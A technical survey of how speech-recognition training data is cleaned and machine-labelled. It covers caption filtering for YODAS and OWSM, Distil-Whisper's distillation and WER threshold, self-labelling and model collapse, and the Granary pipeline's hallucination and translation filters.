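This rule removes much more than the value of θ suggests. If a passage has n utterances and bad ones occur independently, the share of passages that survive is

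share kept = (1 − θ)ⁿ

With five utterances per passage, this gives 59% for θ = 0.10 and 17% for θ = 0.30. The actual shares of hours were 59% and 15%.

To choose θ, Peng and colleagues further trained an existing OWSM model on the data that remained at each setting. They tested each resulting model on English web presentations and on short clips from Common Voice, a collection of recordings of volunteers reading sentences aloud. The table gives the WERs for the presentations and for five of the eleven Common Voice languages.

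| θ | Hours kept | Presentations | English | German | French | Russian | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 283,600 | 5.0% | over 100% | 85.7% | over 100% | 65.5% | over 100% |
| 0.10 | 166,400 | 4.3% | 24.3% | 18.7% | 24.5% | 18.5% | 54.6% |
| 0.20 | 84,800 | 4.4% | 24.2% | 18.0% | 24.0% | 20.6% | 47.3% |
| 0.30 | 43,000 | 4.6% | 25.0% | 17.4% | 22.9% | 22.4% | 47.0% |

Without the score filter, the model often got stuck repeating a few tokens, and its WER exceeded 100% in nine of the eleven languages. Peng and colleagues took this as evidence of substantial misalignment in the raw data, though they had already realigned the text. Realignment can correct timestamps, but it can't add words missing from the captions or remove words that nobody said.

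Training on the unfiltered captions ruined the model's output on short clips but improved its transcription of long English recordings. Peng and colleagues report that its WER on the long presentations fell from 6.7% before this training to 5.0% after it. Filtering more strictly than θ = 0.10 helped in some languages and hurt in others, so they settled on 0.10 and kept 166,000 hours.

Accuracy improved greatly with the cleaned data, especially in languages for which OWSM had previously had little speech. Between versions 3.2 and 4 of the project's CTC model, the WER on FLEURS, a multilingual test of read sentences, fell from 65.2% to 13.3% in Vietnamese and from 48.6% to 15.8% in Turkish. In English it fell only from 7.1% to 6.4%. Version 4 also used a finer representation of the audio, so the new data may not account for all of the improvement. Peng and colleagues did not report separate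 results for manual and automatic captions.

Other projects adopted the cleaned corpus. *OWLS* (2025), a study of how speech recognisers improve with size, described the original transcripts as very noisy and used a cleaned subset of 180,000 hours. The cleaned data still contains some errors. *CS-YODAS* (2026) searched it for speakers who switch between languages and found them in recordings that had passed both language checks. Some apparent switches were transcript errors, such as a Japanese sentence that began with the stray word "param".

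### YODAS v3 and the falling share of manual subtitles

For YODAS v3, Chen and colleagues used a video's uploaded subtitles if it had them and YouTube's automatic captions if it didn't. Uploaded subtitles cover about 41,000 of the corpus's 1.1 million hours, or 3.7%, down from 20% in the first YODAS. The new corpus is far larger, but it has less than half as many hours with uploaded subtitles.

Chen and colleagues suspect that better automatic captions caused the drop, but they also changed how they searched. They prioritized recent uploads and searched for videos in each language separately, which reduced English to less than 2% of the corpus. Almost a quarter of the videos last under a minute, and people may be less likely to subtitle videos that short. Any of these could have lowered the manual share even if creators' habits had stayed the same.

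The language labels may also be wrong. Chen and colleagues took them from YouTube's settings for each video, because identifying the language from the audio would have taken too many resources at this scale. Welsh, with roughly 25,000 hours, is one of the two largest languages in YODAS v3. Whisper's developers had once found that 9,000 hours of supposedly Welsh data were mostly English.

To test the captions, Chen and colleagues trained a separate recogniser for each of seven languages, using 4,500 hours of English and about 100 hours of each other language. They followed the OWSM v4 procedure and varied θ. The table shows the error rates on Common Voice, which are CERs for Japanese and WERs for the rest.

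| Language | θ = 0 | θ = 0.10 | θ = 0.20 | θ = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 15.9% | 15.3% | 15.3% | 15.6% |
| German | 14.4% | 14.6% | 15.4% | 16.3% |
| French | 17.2% | 17.8% | 18.8% | 21.8% |
| Japanese | 27.7% | 29.2% | 30.9% | 34.5% |
| Portuguese | 11.1% | 11.5% | 12.2% | 13.4% |
| Russian | 15.3% | 15.4% | 16.0% | 16.7% |
| Vietnamese | 20.6% | 21.1% | 20.8% | 23.1% |

Results were best without any score filter for six of the seven languages, and no training run failed. Chen and colleagues conclude that YODAS v3 is usable as is, but even without the filter (θ = 0), they had realigned the text and checked the language. The experiment therefore shows only that the score filter, the last of the three cleaning steps, was unnecessary.

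They hypothesise that YouTube's recogniser has improved since the previous version. In *One billion captioned videos* (2017), YouTube reported a 50% improvement in the accuracy of its English captions. Automatic captions can therefore come from recognisers of very different quality, depending on when YouTube captioned the video.

The starting model may explain part of the result. Chen and colleagues began with the smallest OWSM v4 model, which had already been trained on 166,000 hours of cleaned data from the earlier YODAS, whereas Peng and colleagues had begun with a model that predated the project's use of YODAS. Bad captions may do less harm to a recogniser that already handles YouTube speech well.

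The amount of data matters too. If the filter removed the same share as it did in OWSM v4, θ = 0.30 would leave only about 15 of the 100 hours in the smaller languages, and losing that much audio could easily outweigh any gain in quality. English, the only language in which filtering helped (by 0.6 points), had 45 times as much data. This pattern would make sense even if the captions were no better than before.

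Common Voice consists of read sentences, so the scores are weak evidence of performance on the conversations, noise and overlapping voices found in much of YouTube. Chen and colleagues also did not repeat the comparison between manual and automatic captions. To test their hypothesis directly, one could train the same starting model on equal amounts of old and new automatic captions, in the same languages and with the same cleaning.

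Some developers replace the captions altogether, as Granary did for part of YODAS. Teke replaced the Turkish automatic captions with Whisper's transcripts, then removed 1,135 hours of these after a check with a second recogniser. For the last stage of training, Teke also tried a stricter selection of the YouTube clips together with a larger share of human transcripts. This changed the WER by less than 0.1 points on both development sets, which was not statistically significant.

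## Distil-Whisper: training a model on another model's transcripts

Teke used Whisper's transcripts where no reliable subtitles existed. Developers at the AI company Hugging Face trained Distil-Whisper on Whisper's transcripts even though they already had a transcript for every recording. They used the existing transcripts only to decide which of Whisper's to keep. They wanted a smaller and faster version of Whisper, and this kind of compression is called knowledge distillation.

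### From teacher to student

The developers combined nine public datasets, which include audiobooks, telephone calls, meetings and parliamentary debates. The teacher, Whisper large-v2, transcribed all the recordings, which gave the student one consistent style of punctuation and capitalisation to learn. The developers then standardised the original transcript and Whisper's transcript of each recording, calculated the word error rate (WER) between them, and dropped the recording if the WER was above a threshold.

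The student has the same encoder as Whisper, which turns audio into a numerical representation, and the developers kept it fixed during training. They cut the decoder, which writes the text, from 32 layers to two. Those two layers started as copies of the teacher's first and last decoder layers. The student has 756 million parameters, about half as many as the teacher.

Training minimised a weighted sum of two losses:

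L = 0.8 × L_KL + 1.0 × L_PL

L_PL is the usual cross-entropy loss, with Whisper's transcript as the label. L_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. If the teacher gives token v the probability Qᵢ(v) at position i, and the student gives it Pᵢ(v), then

L_KL = Σᵢ Σᵥ Qᵢ(v) × log(Qᵢ(v) / Pᵢ(v))

Suppose the teacher gives "keys" a probability of 0.7 and "cheese" 0.3, and therefore writes "keys". L_PL alone would push the student towards a probability of 1 for "keys", and L_KL alone would push it towards 0.7. With the weights above, the combined loss is smallest when the student gives "keys" a probability of (0.8 × 0.7 + 1) / 1.8, or about 0.87. The student thus learns which word the teacher chose and something about how close the choice was, but neither loss uses the original transcript.

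Some of the original transcripts may also have been machine-made. People's Speech supplied 12,000 of the 21,170 hours, and Biswas and colleagues judged that recognisers had often produced its transcripts. For those recordings, the filter may have compared one recogniser's transcript with another's, and so kept the errors that both made.

### The 10% threshold

To choose the threshold, the developers trained a student at each of seven settings for 10,000 steps, an eighth of the full training run. The table shows the average WER on validation data from the datasets used in training ("familiar") and from three other datasets ("unfamiliar").

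| Threshold | Overall | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Data removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13.4% | 14.8% | 9.1% | 0.0% |
| 80% | 12.1% | 13.5% | 7.5% | 6.2% |
| 40% | 12.0% | 13.3% | 7.4% | 11.9% |
| 20% | 11.7% | 13.1% | 7.3% | 24.2% |
| 15% | 11.7% | 13.0% | 7.4% | 32.0% |
| 10% | 11.4% | 12.6% | 7.4% | 45.4% |
| 5% | 11.4% | 12.6% | 7.3% | 60.3% |

The developers chose 10% as a compromise. They argue that a loose threshold lets in mistranscribed and hallucinated text, while a tight one keeps only the easiest recordings and wastes data. The table supports their argument against a loose threshold. Removing the worst 6.2% of the data lowered the overall WER by 1.3 points, and removing a further 39% lowered it by only 0.7.

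The table does not show the second half, because the 5% threshold did as well as the 10% one. The developers suggest that longer training might have favoured looser thresholds, since a student model trained on the same recordings many times benefits more from extra data.

Experiments in Arabic give better evidence that a threshold can be too tight. Waheed, Kadaoui and Abdul-Mageed (2024), in *To Distill or Not to Distill?*, used the same method with the same teacher, which is far less accurate in Arabic than in English. A threshold of 80% removed about 28% of their data and gave the best overall results, closely followed by 20%. Tightening it from 20% to 10% made the students worse. When the teacher is inaccurate, a strict filter probably removes most of the dialects and difficult recordings that the student needs to learn from.

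Even a 10% threshold lets isolated errors through. A ten-word segment with one wrong word has a WER of exactly 10%, so it stays. If Whisper writes "cheese" for "keys" in otherwise correct sentences, most of those sentences will pass. The filter therefore works well against transcripts that fail as a whole, but much less well against the small, systematic errors that a student model is most likely to copy.

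### Accuracy, repeated phrases and inserted words

On short recordings from four datasets it was not trained on, the student had an average WER of 10.1%, compared with 9.1% for its teacher, and was 5.8 times as fast. The student did better than its teacher on one set of financial meetings (3.3% against 3.8%) but worse on FLEURS (6.3% against 4.2%).

On long recordings, the student had a WER of 11.6% and the teacher 11.7% when both transcribed overlapping 30-second chunks that were then joined together. Whisper's original, slower method transcribes the recording in order and uses Whisper's own timestamps to decide where each new window begins. With that method, the teacher's WER was 10.4%, so the student's slight advantage depends on how the teacher was run.

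*Distil-Whisper* also compares the kinds of errors in transcripts of the long recordings, for this student and for a smaller one trained from Whisper medium.en. It counts a five-word sequence as a repeat if it occurs more than once in a transcript.

| Model | Repeats | Insertions | Substitutions | Deletions | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 23,792 | 3.3% | 3.9% | 4.5% | 11.7% |
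| Its student | 18,503 | 2.1% | 5.3% | 4.2% | 11.6% |
| Whisper medium.en | 23,549 | 3.5% | 4.2% | 4.6% | 12.3% |
| Its student | 18,918 | 2.5% | 5.6% | 4.4% | 12.4% |

Both students inserted fewer words than their teachers but substituted more. The developers conclude that the students hallucinate less. The insertion rates are better evidence for this than the count of repeats, because speakers also repeat themselves. A model that gets more words wrong will mistranscribe some of these genuine repeats, which lowers the count even if the model hallucinates just as much.

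The filter may explain the drop in insertions. A hallucinated sentence adds many words to a transcript, which raises its WER and usually gets the transcript removed, so the student is rarely trained on one. The smaller decoder is another possible cause, since it has less capacity to continue a sentence from learned language patterns alone. The developers didn't report insertions for a student trained without the filter, a comparison that would help separate the two causes. All the recordings contain speech, so the results don't show what the models output when nobody is talking.

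### How a student can surpass its teacher

A student can average out its teacher's random errors, as the counting argument predicts. Filtering the transcripts can also help the student learn to handle recordings on which its teacher usually fails. Suppose Whisper transcribes 40 of 100 similar recordings well and gets stuck repeating a phrase in the other 60. If a filter removes nearly all of the 60 bad transcripts, the student trains almost entirely on good ones.

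Specialisation also helps the student. After only 10,000 training steps, a Distil-Whisper student with a 16-layer decoder had a WER of 11.3% on familiar datasets, compared with the teacher's 12.8%. On unfamiliar datasets it did slightly worse than the teacher, at 5.4% compared with 5.3%, so its advantage was limited to the kinds of recording it had trained on.

The gains were larger in Arabic. The best student in the study by Waheed and colleagues had an average WER of 45.0% over ten test sets, compared with 55.1% for its teacher. The student learned from about 500 hours of speech and had roughly three quarters as many parameters as the teacher. Much of the improvement came from the dialects that the teacher handled worst. The WER fell from 106.4% to 74.6% in Algerian Arabic, but rose from 51.1% to 51.4% in Palestinian Arabic.

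A WER can exceed 100% only if the transcripts contain inserted words, so the teacher must have been adding words to its transcripts of Algerian speech. The researchers also read the worst transcripts from five models, where more than 75% of the characters were wrong. Whisper medium, which is smaller than the teacher, produced 635 such transcripts, and hallucination was the most common problem. One of the distilled students produced 108, and most of its errors were misrecognised dialect words and names. It also translated dialect into Modern Standard Arabic less often than the Whisper and SeamlessM4T models in the comparison did.

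Machine labels can be better training material than human ones. Hwang, Sim and colleagues (2022), in *Pseudo Label Is Better Than Human Label*, trained a Google recogniser that transcribes speech as it arrives. Its WER was 5.9% with human labels and 5.1% with labels from a large teacher. The teacher could use the audio after a word as well as before it, and had a WER of 4.0% on Google's voice searches. Hwang and colleagues name the consistency of transcripts as one factor in how well a recogniser learns. A single teacher tends to write a hesitation or product name the same way each time, while two people may write it differently.

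### Filtering without human transcripts

Distil-Whisper's filter needs a transcript of every recording, and many languages have few transcripts. In *uDistil-Whisper*, Waheed, Kadaoui and colleagues (2024) looked for ways to recognise bad pseudo-labels without one. Their most successful filter removed labels that differed greatly from the transcripts of a second recogniser, Meta's SeamlessM4T. Another used SONAR, a model that represents both speech and text as lists of numbers, and removed labels whose numbers did not closely match those of the audio. They also tried filtering by Whisper's confidence, by the probability that a language model gave to the text, and by how closely the recording matched synthetic speech generated from the label.

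They measured how well three of these filters could find labels with a WER above 80%, using the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a filter scores a random bad label worse than a random acceptable one, so guessing gives 0.5. It was 0.82 for the second recogniser, 0.77 for SONAR and 0.68 for Whisper's confidence. Confidence is a poor guide because a model can assign high probability to a sentence that was never spoken.

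Each filter removed about 27% of the data, to match the 80% threshold in the earlier Arabic study. The table gives the average WER of students with the full encoder and half of the decoder layers, trained on about 100 hours. The Saudi recordings come from a separate dataset, SADA.

| Model | Standard benchmarks | Saudi recordings | Five other dialects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (Whisper large-v2) | 41.9% | 69.8% | 68.2% |
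| Student, no filter | 40.1% | 70.7% | 65.8% |
| Student, human transcripts | 35.3% | 66.9% | 61.1% |
| Student, second recogniser | 36.3% | 64.6% | 62.6% |
| Student, SONAR | 35.5% | 58.7% | 60.6% |

Filtering with SONAR worked about as well as filtering with human transcripts on two of the tests and much better on the third. But the human transcripts were used with a very lenient threshold, so they may still be better for finding errors. A smaller student trained without any filter had a WER of 43.1% on the benchmarks, worse than its teacher. Filtering with the second recogniser lowered it to 40.0%.

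The Swahili results are more mixed than the averages. On readings from the Bible, the student's WER was 58.9%, against 101.3% for Whisper, and its character error rate (CER) was 14.1%, against 44.4%. On FLEURS the student's WER was also lower, 51.8% against 54.6%, but the CERs were almost identical. On one other test set the student did worse than Whisper.

These filters do not fully remove the need for human labels, because SeamlessM4T and SONAR also learned from existing data and cover only certain languages. Two recognisers can also produce the same wrong word. Someone could also tamper with the unlabelled recordings to make a teacher produce harmful labels, an attack called data poisoning.

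### Models that label their own training data

In some systems the teacher is an earlier state of the student, so an error can return to the model that made it. Unified Speech Recognition (USR), which can transcribe sound, lip movements or both, works this way. After each training step, it updates the teacher's parameters θ_T with those of the student, θ_S:

θ_T ← τ × θ_T + (1 − τ) × θ_S

The value of τ starts at 0.998 and rises to 1, so the teacher is a slowly changing average of past students. If the teacher omits a sentence, the student learns to make the same omission, which then passes to the next teacher.

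*Pay Attention to CTC* (Haliassos, Mira and Petridis, 2026) gives examples of USR's errors on long recordings of a kind it had not trained on. In one, a speaker talks about breaking a "cycle of suffering" and, 20 words later, mentions the end "of every yoga class". USR wrote "this cycle of every yoga class", omitting everything in between. It may have skipped ahead because "of" appears in both phrases. In another recording, about a pebble at the bottom of a stream, USR repeated "the stream" many times and never transcribed the rest of the sentence.

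Part of the problem was that the longest recording with a human transcript in the training data lasted about six seconds, while the unlabelled recordings lasted up to 24. USR also discarded tokens to which the teacher gave a probability below 0.8, but this would do little against repetition, because a phrase that has already occurred five times is easy to predict.

Haliassos and colleagues changed how the decoder learns in their version, USR 2.0. Like the original, it has a second output that uses CTC, the method behind many alignment scores. CTC works through the audio in order, so it is less likely to skip or repeat a passage. In about half of the training steps, the teacher's decoder receives the CTC transcript as if it were its own output and predicts the next token at each point. The WER on LibriSpeech, which was unfamiliar to both versions, fell from 25.3% to 15.4%.

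A further experiment shows how easily an ordinary test can miss the problem. When both outputs learned only from labels that the decoder had written one token at a time, the WER was 2.8% on familiar recordings and 52.3% on unfamiliar ones. When the CTC transcript guided the labels throughout, the figures were 3.2% and 24.2%. Testing on familiar recordings alone would have favoured the much less reliable model. (The references for the unfamiliar recordings were Whisper's transcripts, but Whisper's own errors could hardly account for such a large gap.)

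The feedback loop may have caused these failures, but this is less certain, because decoders of this type often skip or repeat text in long recordings even without self-labelling. Haliassos and colleagues found that as recordings got longer, USR got worse faster than BRAVEn, which was trained without such a loop. They consider the loop the likely reason. On LibriSpeech, however, USR did better than BRAVEn, which had a word error rate of 38.4%.

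Self-labelling can also fail completely. In *SlimIPL*, Likhomanenko, Xu and colleagues (2020) trained a recogniser on ten hours of transcribed audiobooks and then on its own transcripts of 960 more hours. When it relabelled the audio after every update, training broke down and the transcripts became empty. *Continuous Pseudo-Labeling from the Start* (2022) describes the same danger, in which labels reinforce themselves until they carry almost no information. A model can easily learn to output empty transcripts, as Bataev's experiments with deleted words also suggest.

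Likhomanenko and colleagues prevented this by storing labels from earlier states of the model and replacing only a few at a time. With 1,000 batches in storage, the WER was 14.0% on the harder validation set. The result also depended on how good the model was when it began to label its own data. When it began after 5,000 updates on human transcripts, instead of the 20,000 used in the successful run, the WER was 56.8%. But with 100 hours of human transcripts, a run without stored labels could do just as well as one with them.

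### Repeated rounds

Relabelling in separate rounds is more stable. Xu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2020), in *Iterative Pseudo-Labeling for Speech Recognition*, trained a recogniser on human transcripts, used it to label more audiobooks, trained a new recogniser on both sets of transcripts, and repeated the process. The table shows the WER after each round. The last column is for a faster method that kept training the same model and refreshed its labels up to 80 times.

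| Human-labelled | Unlabelled | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Up to 80 refreshes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 860 hours | 27.8% | 17.1% | 15.8% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| 100 hours | about 55,000 hours | 27.8% | 16.3% | 12.9% | 11.0% | 7.9% |
| 960 hours | 54,000 hours | 7.3% | 5.0% | 4.7% | 4.6% | 4.1% |

Every round helped, though by less each time. The improvement has to come from somewhere, because a model's own guesses contain no new information. If a model samples labels from its own probabilities and trains on them, the average change to its parameters is zero:

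Σ_y p(y | x) × ∇ log p(y | x) = ∇ Σ_y p(y | x) = ∇ 1 = 0

Here ∇ stands for the direction in which training would move the parameters. In practice, a recogniser's most probable transcript is used as the label, and training on it mostly increases the probability the recogniser assigns to the output it already produces.

Xu and colleagues added information in two ways. A separate language model, trained on books, helped to choose the labels, so they were often better than the recogniser's own first guess. The researchers also hid parts of the audio during training, so the student had to produce the full label from an incomplete recording. When they left out both, the unlabelled audio did not help. However, *Continuous Soft Pseudo-Labeling in ASR* (2022) notes that a recogniser can overfit to the language model.

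By the same counting argument, repeated rounds of relabelling should also strengthen whichever answer is already in the majority. Suppose a student model cannot tell 100 recordings of a word apart, and its teacher labels 60 of them correctly and 40 with the same wrong word. The student will write the right word every time, so all 100 labels will be correct in the next round. If the teacher gets only 40 right and gives the other 60 the same wrong word, none of the labels in the next round will be correct. Relabelling can therefore improve a recogniser overall while making some of its errors permanent.

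OpenAI used machine transcripts for training on a far larger scale. The *whisper-large-v3* model card lists one million hours of weakly labelled audio and four million hours that Whisper large-v2 had transcribed, so at least 80% of the labels were machine-made. OpenAI trained the new model on this mixture for two epochs, and it makes 10% to 20% fewer errors than large-v2 in a wide range of languages.

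That result shows that a recogniser can improve when most of its labels come from its predecessor. It is unclear how much the pseudo-labels contributed, because OpenAI also used more weakly labelled audio than for the original Whisper and gave the model a more detailed representation of the sound. OpenAI does not say in the model card whether or how it filtered the four million hours. It later derived *whisper large v3 turbo* from large-v3 by reducing the number of decoder layers from 32 to four and training the model further.

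### Model collapse

Model collapse is the gradual decline of generative models that train on the output of earlier ones. Rare material usually disappears first, because a model generates it less often than it occurred in the original data, and the next model trains on even less of it. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025) summarise this research in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' generated outputs?* and distinguish between replacing old data and adding to it.

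A simple case shows why the difference matters. Suppose a model estimates an average from n real samples with variance σ², then generates n new samples around its estimate for the next model. If each model learns only from the newest samples, every round adds an independent error with variance σ²/n, and after t rounds the total is t × σ²/n. If the new samples join the old ones, the latest batch is only one of t, and its error has 1/t of the influence. The variance is then

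(σ²/n) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many rounds follow. After ten rounds, the variance is ten times its original value if new data replaces the old, but 1.55 times if the data accumulates. Vu and colleagues cite work that extends the same limit to other models. Xu and colleagues kept the human transcripts in every round, and OpenAI kept a million hours of weakly labelled audio, so both projects were closer to accumulation than to replacement.

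A further safeguard in transcription is that the labels describe recordings of real people, which stay the same from one round of training to the next. If a teacher model replaces a rare surname with a common one, the rare surname is still in the audio, and a better recogniser or a human listener can recover it. Text that a language model generates freely has no such source to show what is missing. The safeguard would be weaker if the audio were also synthetic.

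Real audio doesn't help with an accent that every teacher model mistranscribes, though. The theory above covers random errors that build up from round to round, but an error the teachers share can be fully present from the first round.

Collapse has occurred in speech recognition in a narrow sense. In experiments by Likhomanenko and colleagues, a model relabelling its own data within a single training run produced empty transcripts. A slower collapse, in which each new recogniser learns from the last and rare words or accents gradually disappear, remains a prediction. Experiments by Xu and colleagues come closest to testing it, but they used audiobooks, kept human labels and measured only overall WER, which could keep falling while recognition of rare words got worse.

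Developers also train recognisers on one another's output. Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR, for example, was trained on the output of several systems. Vu and colleagues studied this kind of training in language models and found that it can help, because a model may learn things missing from its own data. It can also make the models more alike. For speech, that would weaken every filter that relies on two recognisers making different mistakes.

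## MOSEL and Granary: a corpus labelled by a chain of models

Granary, which NVIDIA released in 2025, is a corpus of speech in 25 European languages. Whisper produced most of its transcripts, the language model Qwen restored their punctuation and capitals, and another language model, EuroLLM, translated many of them into English. Each model after Whisper worked from the previous one's text, so an early mistake could end up in both the transcript and its translation.

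### MOSEL's truncated transcripts

Much of Granary's audio comes from *MOSEL* (Gaido, Papi and colleagues, 2024), which catalogued 950,000 hours of freely reusable speech in the official languages of the European Union. Many of these languages had almost no transcribed speech (19 hours in Maltese, 20 in Danish), so the team ran Whisper large-v3 over 441,000 hours of untranscribed recordings, mostly European Parliament speeches from a collection called VoxPopuli. They put the cost at just over $100,000 of cloud computing. Human transcription at American rates would have cost at least $40 million.

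Gaido and colleagues set Whisper to write in the language given by VoxPopuli's labels. When they later had Whisper identify the language of the recordings labelled Maltese, it classified only 77% as Maltese and 10% as English. Manual checks mostly confirmed these results, so Whisper had been set to write Maltese for some English speech.

Even these labels were useful. Sixteen hours of human-transcribed Maltese were too few to train a recogniser. With the machine transcripts added, the model had a word error rate (WER) of 39.4% on Common Voice, and 23.8% after Gaido and colleagues removed other languages and obvious hallucinations. Whisper's own WER was 80.8%. However, the only human-transcribed Maltese in their catalogue came from Common Voice and FLEURS, which also supplied the tests. The new model was therefore trained on human transcripts of recordings very similar to the test recordings,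 which probably explains part of its lead over Whisper.

Missing text was the defect that most concerned Koluguri, Sekoyan and colleagues (2025). *Granary* gives an example from a parliamentary debate about vaccines. MOSEL's transcript ends with "Thank you very much for your attention", but the recording continues, "And thank you very much, Madam. Colleagues, our debate is closed." The transcript lacks 11 of the 28 words. The missing part sounds like the chair's reply, so Whisper may have stopped at the pause between speakers. A student model trained on many such transcripts could learn to stop early too.

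### From recording to transcript

Suppose a ten-minute French cooking video enters Granary's pipeline. Whisper's transcript replaces any YouTube captions that came with it, because Koluguri and colleagues found that machine transcripts gave better results when they cut recordings into utterances.

A voice activity detector called Silero marks the parts of the video that contain speech, with a margin of 0.4 seconds, and Whisper transcribes only those parts. Koluguri and colleagues report that this reduced hallucinations and left few truncated transcripts. But if the detector misses a quiet remark, Whisper never receives it, and the later text filters cannot detect the omission.

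According to NVIDIA's *Granary Dataset Creation Pipeline*, the software runs Whisper once to identify the language and again to transcribe the speech. Whisper's timestamps separate speech from silence well but locate individual words poorly, so after cutting the video into utterances, the software transcribes each one again with Whisper.

The pipeline drops recordings if Whisper detects more than one language or a language that doesn't match the label. For VoxPopuli, where an interpreter's voice often overlaps with the speaker's, it also drops recordings if Whisper assigns its chosen language a probability below 0.8. These checks remove an Italian video mislabelled as French, for example. They can also remove good data. Gaido and colleagues found that Whisper sometimes identified Maltese speech as Italian or Arabic. Because Whisper both identifies the language and writes the transcript, a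 confident mistake about the language can pass the check and produce a transcript in the wrong language.

### Hallucination flags and character filters

Next, the pipeline uses three flags to mark likely hallucinations and discards any transcript with at least one flag. NVIDIA's *Source code for sdp.processors.inference.asr.utils.whisper_hallucinations* (2025) contains the rules, and users can change the default thresholds.

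The flag for repeated sequences marks a transcript if the number of different words divided by the total number of words is 0.4 or less. A sentence of ten different words passes if Whisper writes it twice, with a score of 0.5, but is marked if Whisper writes it three times, with a score of 0.33. Punctuation and capitals can also let repetition through, because the code treats "No," "no," and "no." as three different words. Gaido and colleagues give an example in which Whisper transcribed the single word "here" as "hey" four times, "here" once and "no" eight times. By NVIDIA's count, seven of those 13 words are different, so the transcript scores 0.54 and passes. The older rule on the dataset card for *MOSEL* looks for a word that occurs at least four times in a repeated sequence, and would probably have caught it.

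Another flag marks words with at least 25 characters, or at least four times as many as the next longest word. It catches run-together nonsense, but it would also remove any correct German sentence containing *Geschwindigkeitsbegrenzung*, the 26-letter word for a speed limit. MOSEL's threshold was 40 characters.

The last flag checks transcripts against lists of phrases that Whisper often invents, which Koluguri and colleagues compiled for each language. Examples include the French subtitle credit "Sous-titrage Société Radio-Canada" and the English "Thank you very much". The code marks a transcript only if all of it, ignoring full stops, question marks and exclamation marks, matches a listed phrase. It therefore misses a false "Thank you very much" at the end of a real sentence, and the pipeline discards a correct label when a speaker says only those four words.

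A filter on the character rate then removes transcripts with too few or too many characters for the length of the audio. This catches a long recording with a two-word transcript, but smaller gaps are harder to find. In the parliamentary example, the missing words make up a third of the characters. If the full transcript had 15 characters per second, the truncated one would have 10, a rate a slow speaker could also produce.

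The character-set filter allows more than 300 letters and symbols, enough to write all 25 languages. It can find Chinese characters in a French transcript but not Spanish words, because the filter permits every letter Spanish uses.

All these filters can miss an ordinary wrong word. Suppose the cook says "Ajoutez du citron sur le poisson" (add lemon to the fish) and Whisper writes "poison", which means the same as in English. The transcript is still in French, contains no repetition and has a normal length. Comparing it with another recogniser's output might reveal the error. Granary's pipeline doesn't do this, but the one in *Building a Production Greek-English Speech Recognizer* checks each transcript against those of several independent recognisers.

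### Punctuation and translation

The pipeline then instructs Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct to correct the transcript's punctuation and capitals. If Qwen's version differs from Whisper's by a character error rate (CER) of more than 5%, the pipeline keeps Whisper's. This prevents Qwen from rewriting whole sentences but still allows changes to single words. For example, deleting "not" and the space after it removes four characters, which is within the limit for any text of at least 80 characters.

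Koluguri and colleagues say this margin may help, because Qwen could correct typing errors, but the quality of its changes still needs testing. In a longer passage about cooking, Qwen might well restore "poisson" from context. But because it has no access to the audio, it could equally replace an unusual but correct name with a more common one.

EuroLLM-9B then translates the transcript into English. Koluguri and colleagues chose it after comparing several models on Flores, a set of written texts. They had rejected Qwen for this task because it hallucinated. Their translation filters check the ratio of the two texts' lengths, the characters and the language. A separate model estimates the quality of each translation.

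The quality score depends only on the two texts. If t is the transcript and e is the translation, then

score = f(t, e)

This formula does not use the audio. If Whisper's transcript contains "poison" and EuroLLM translates the sentence as "Add lemon to the poison", the translation matches the transcript and can receive a high score. If EuroLLM instead uses the context to translate the word as "fish", the translation matches what the cook said but not the transcript, so its score may be lower. The score can therefore help detect bad translations, but it helps detect misheard words only when they make the text so strange that the translation suffers too.

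A hypothetical calculation shows how the errors add up. Suppose that 95% of the transcripts are right, and that EuroLLM translates 92% of those correctly. The share of pairs that are right throughout is

0.95 × 0.92 = 0.874, or about 87%

Suppose that a perfect quality filter removes every translation that does not match its transcript. Out of 1,000 pairs, it keeps 874 in which both the transcript and the translation are correct. If EuroLLM translates wrong transcripts as faithfully as correct ones, the filter also keeps 46 of the 50 pairs with a wrong transcript. The share of correct pairs rises to 874 out of 920, or 95% again. Even a perfect filter of this kind cannot make the translated data more accurate than the transcripts.

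### Hours removed

Koluguri and colleagues started with about 1.06 million hours and kept 643,000. YouTube-Commons is another collection of openly licensed YouTube videos.

| Source | Hours before | Hours after | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| YODAS | 363,549 | 192,172 | 52.9% |
| YouTube-Commons | 255,334 | 122,475 | 48.0% |
| MOSEL | 440,713 | 328,591 | 74.6% |
| Total | 1,059,596 | 643,238 | 60.7% |

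The losses vary greatly between languages. Only about 20% of the Bulgarian and Ukrainian hours in YODAS remained, mainly because many language labels were wrong. Granary has just 933 hours of Ukrainian, compared with about 275,000 of English. It also has 4,468 hours of Slovak, although MOSEL alone had supplied 12,100, so at least 63% of the Slovak audio was lost. Perhaps Whisper often mislabelled Slovak as Czech, which is very similar.

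These shares are weak evidence of how accurate the remaining labels are. On FLEURS, Whisper gets about three quarters of the words wrong in Maltese, yet Granary contains about 4,000 hours of Maltese. The language check and the hallucination flags will have removed many of the worst transcripts, but a transcript full of wrong words that look plausible could easily pass both.

### The comparison with MOSEL

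To test the pipeline, Koluguri and colleagues trained the same 120-million-parameter recogniser on VoxPopuli recordings with either MOSEL's transcripts or Granary's. They first filtered the MOSEL transcripts using MOSEL's hallucination flags and language results. The table gives the WERs. The stricter FLEURS score also counts errors in punctuation and capitals.

| Language | Labels | Hours | FLEURS | FLEURS, strict | VoxPopuli |
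|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | MOSEL | 23,500 | 15.8% | 21.7% | 7.4% |
| English | Granary | 14,000 | 13.9% | 19.6% | 7.3% |
| Croatian | MOSEL | 2,700 | 17.9% | 22.9% | 20.8% |
| Croatian | Granary | 2,100 | 17.1% | 21.8% | 20.4% |

Granary's labels did at least as well as MOSEL's on every test in the table, with 40% fewer hours in English and 22% fewer in Croatian. The English results were closer on other tests. Average WER on the Open ASR Leaderboard datasets was 12.6% with Granary and 12.7% with MOSEL. On Common Voice, Granary was slightly worse (26.4% against 26.2%) when scoring ignored punctuation and capitals.

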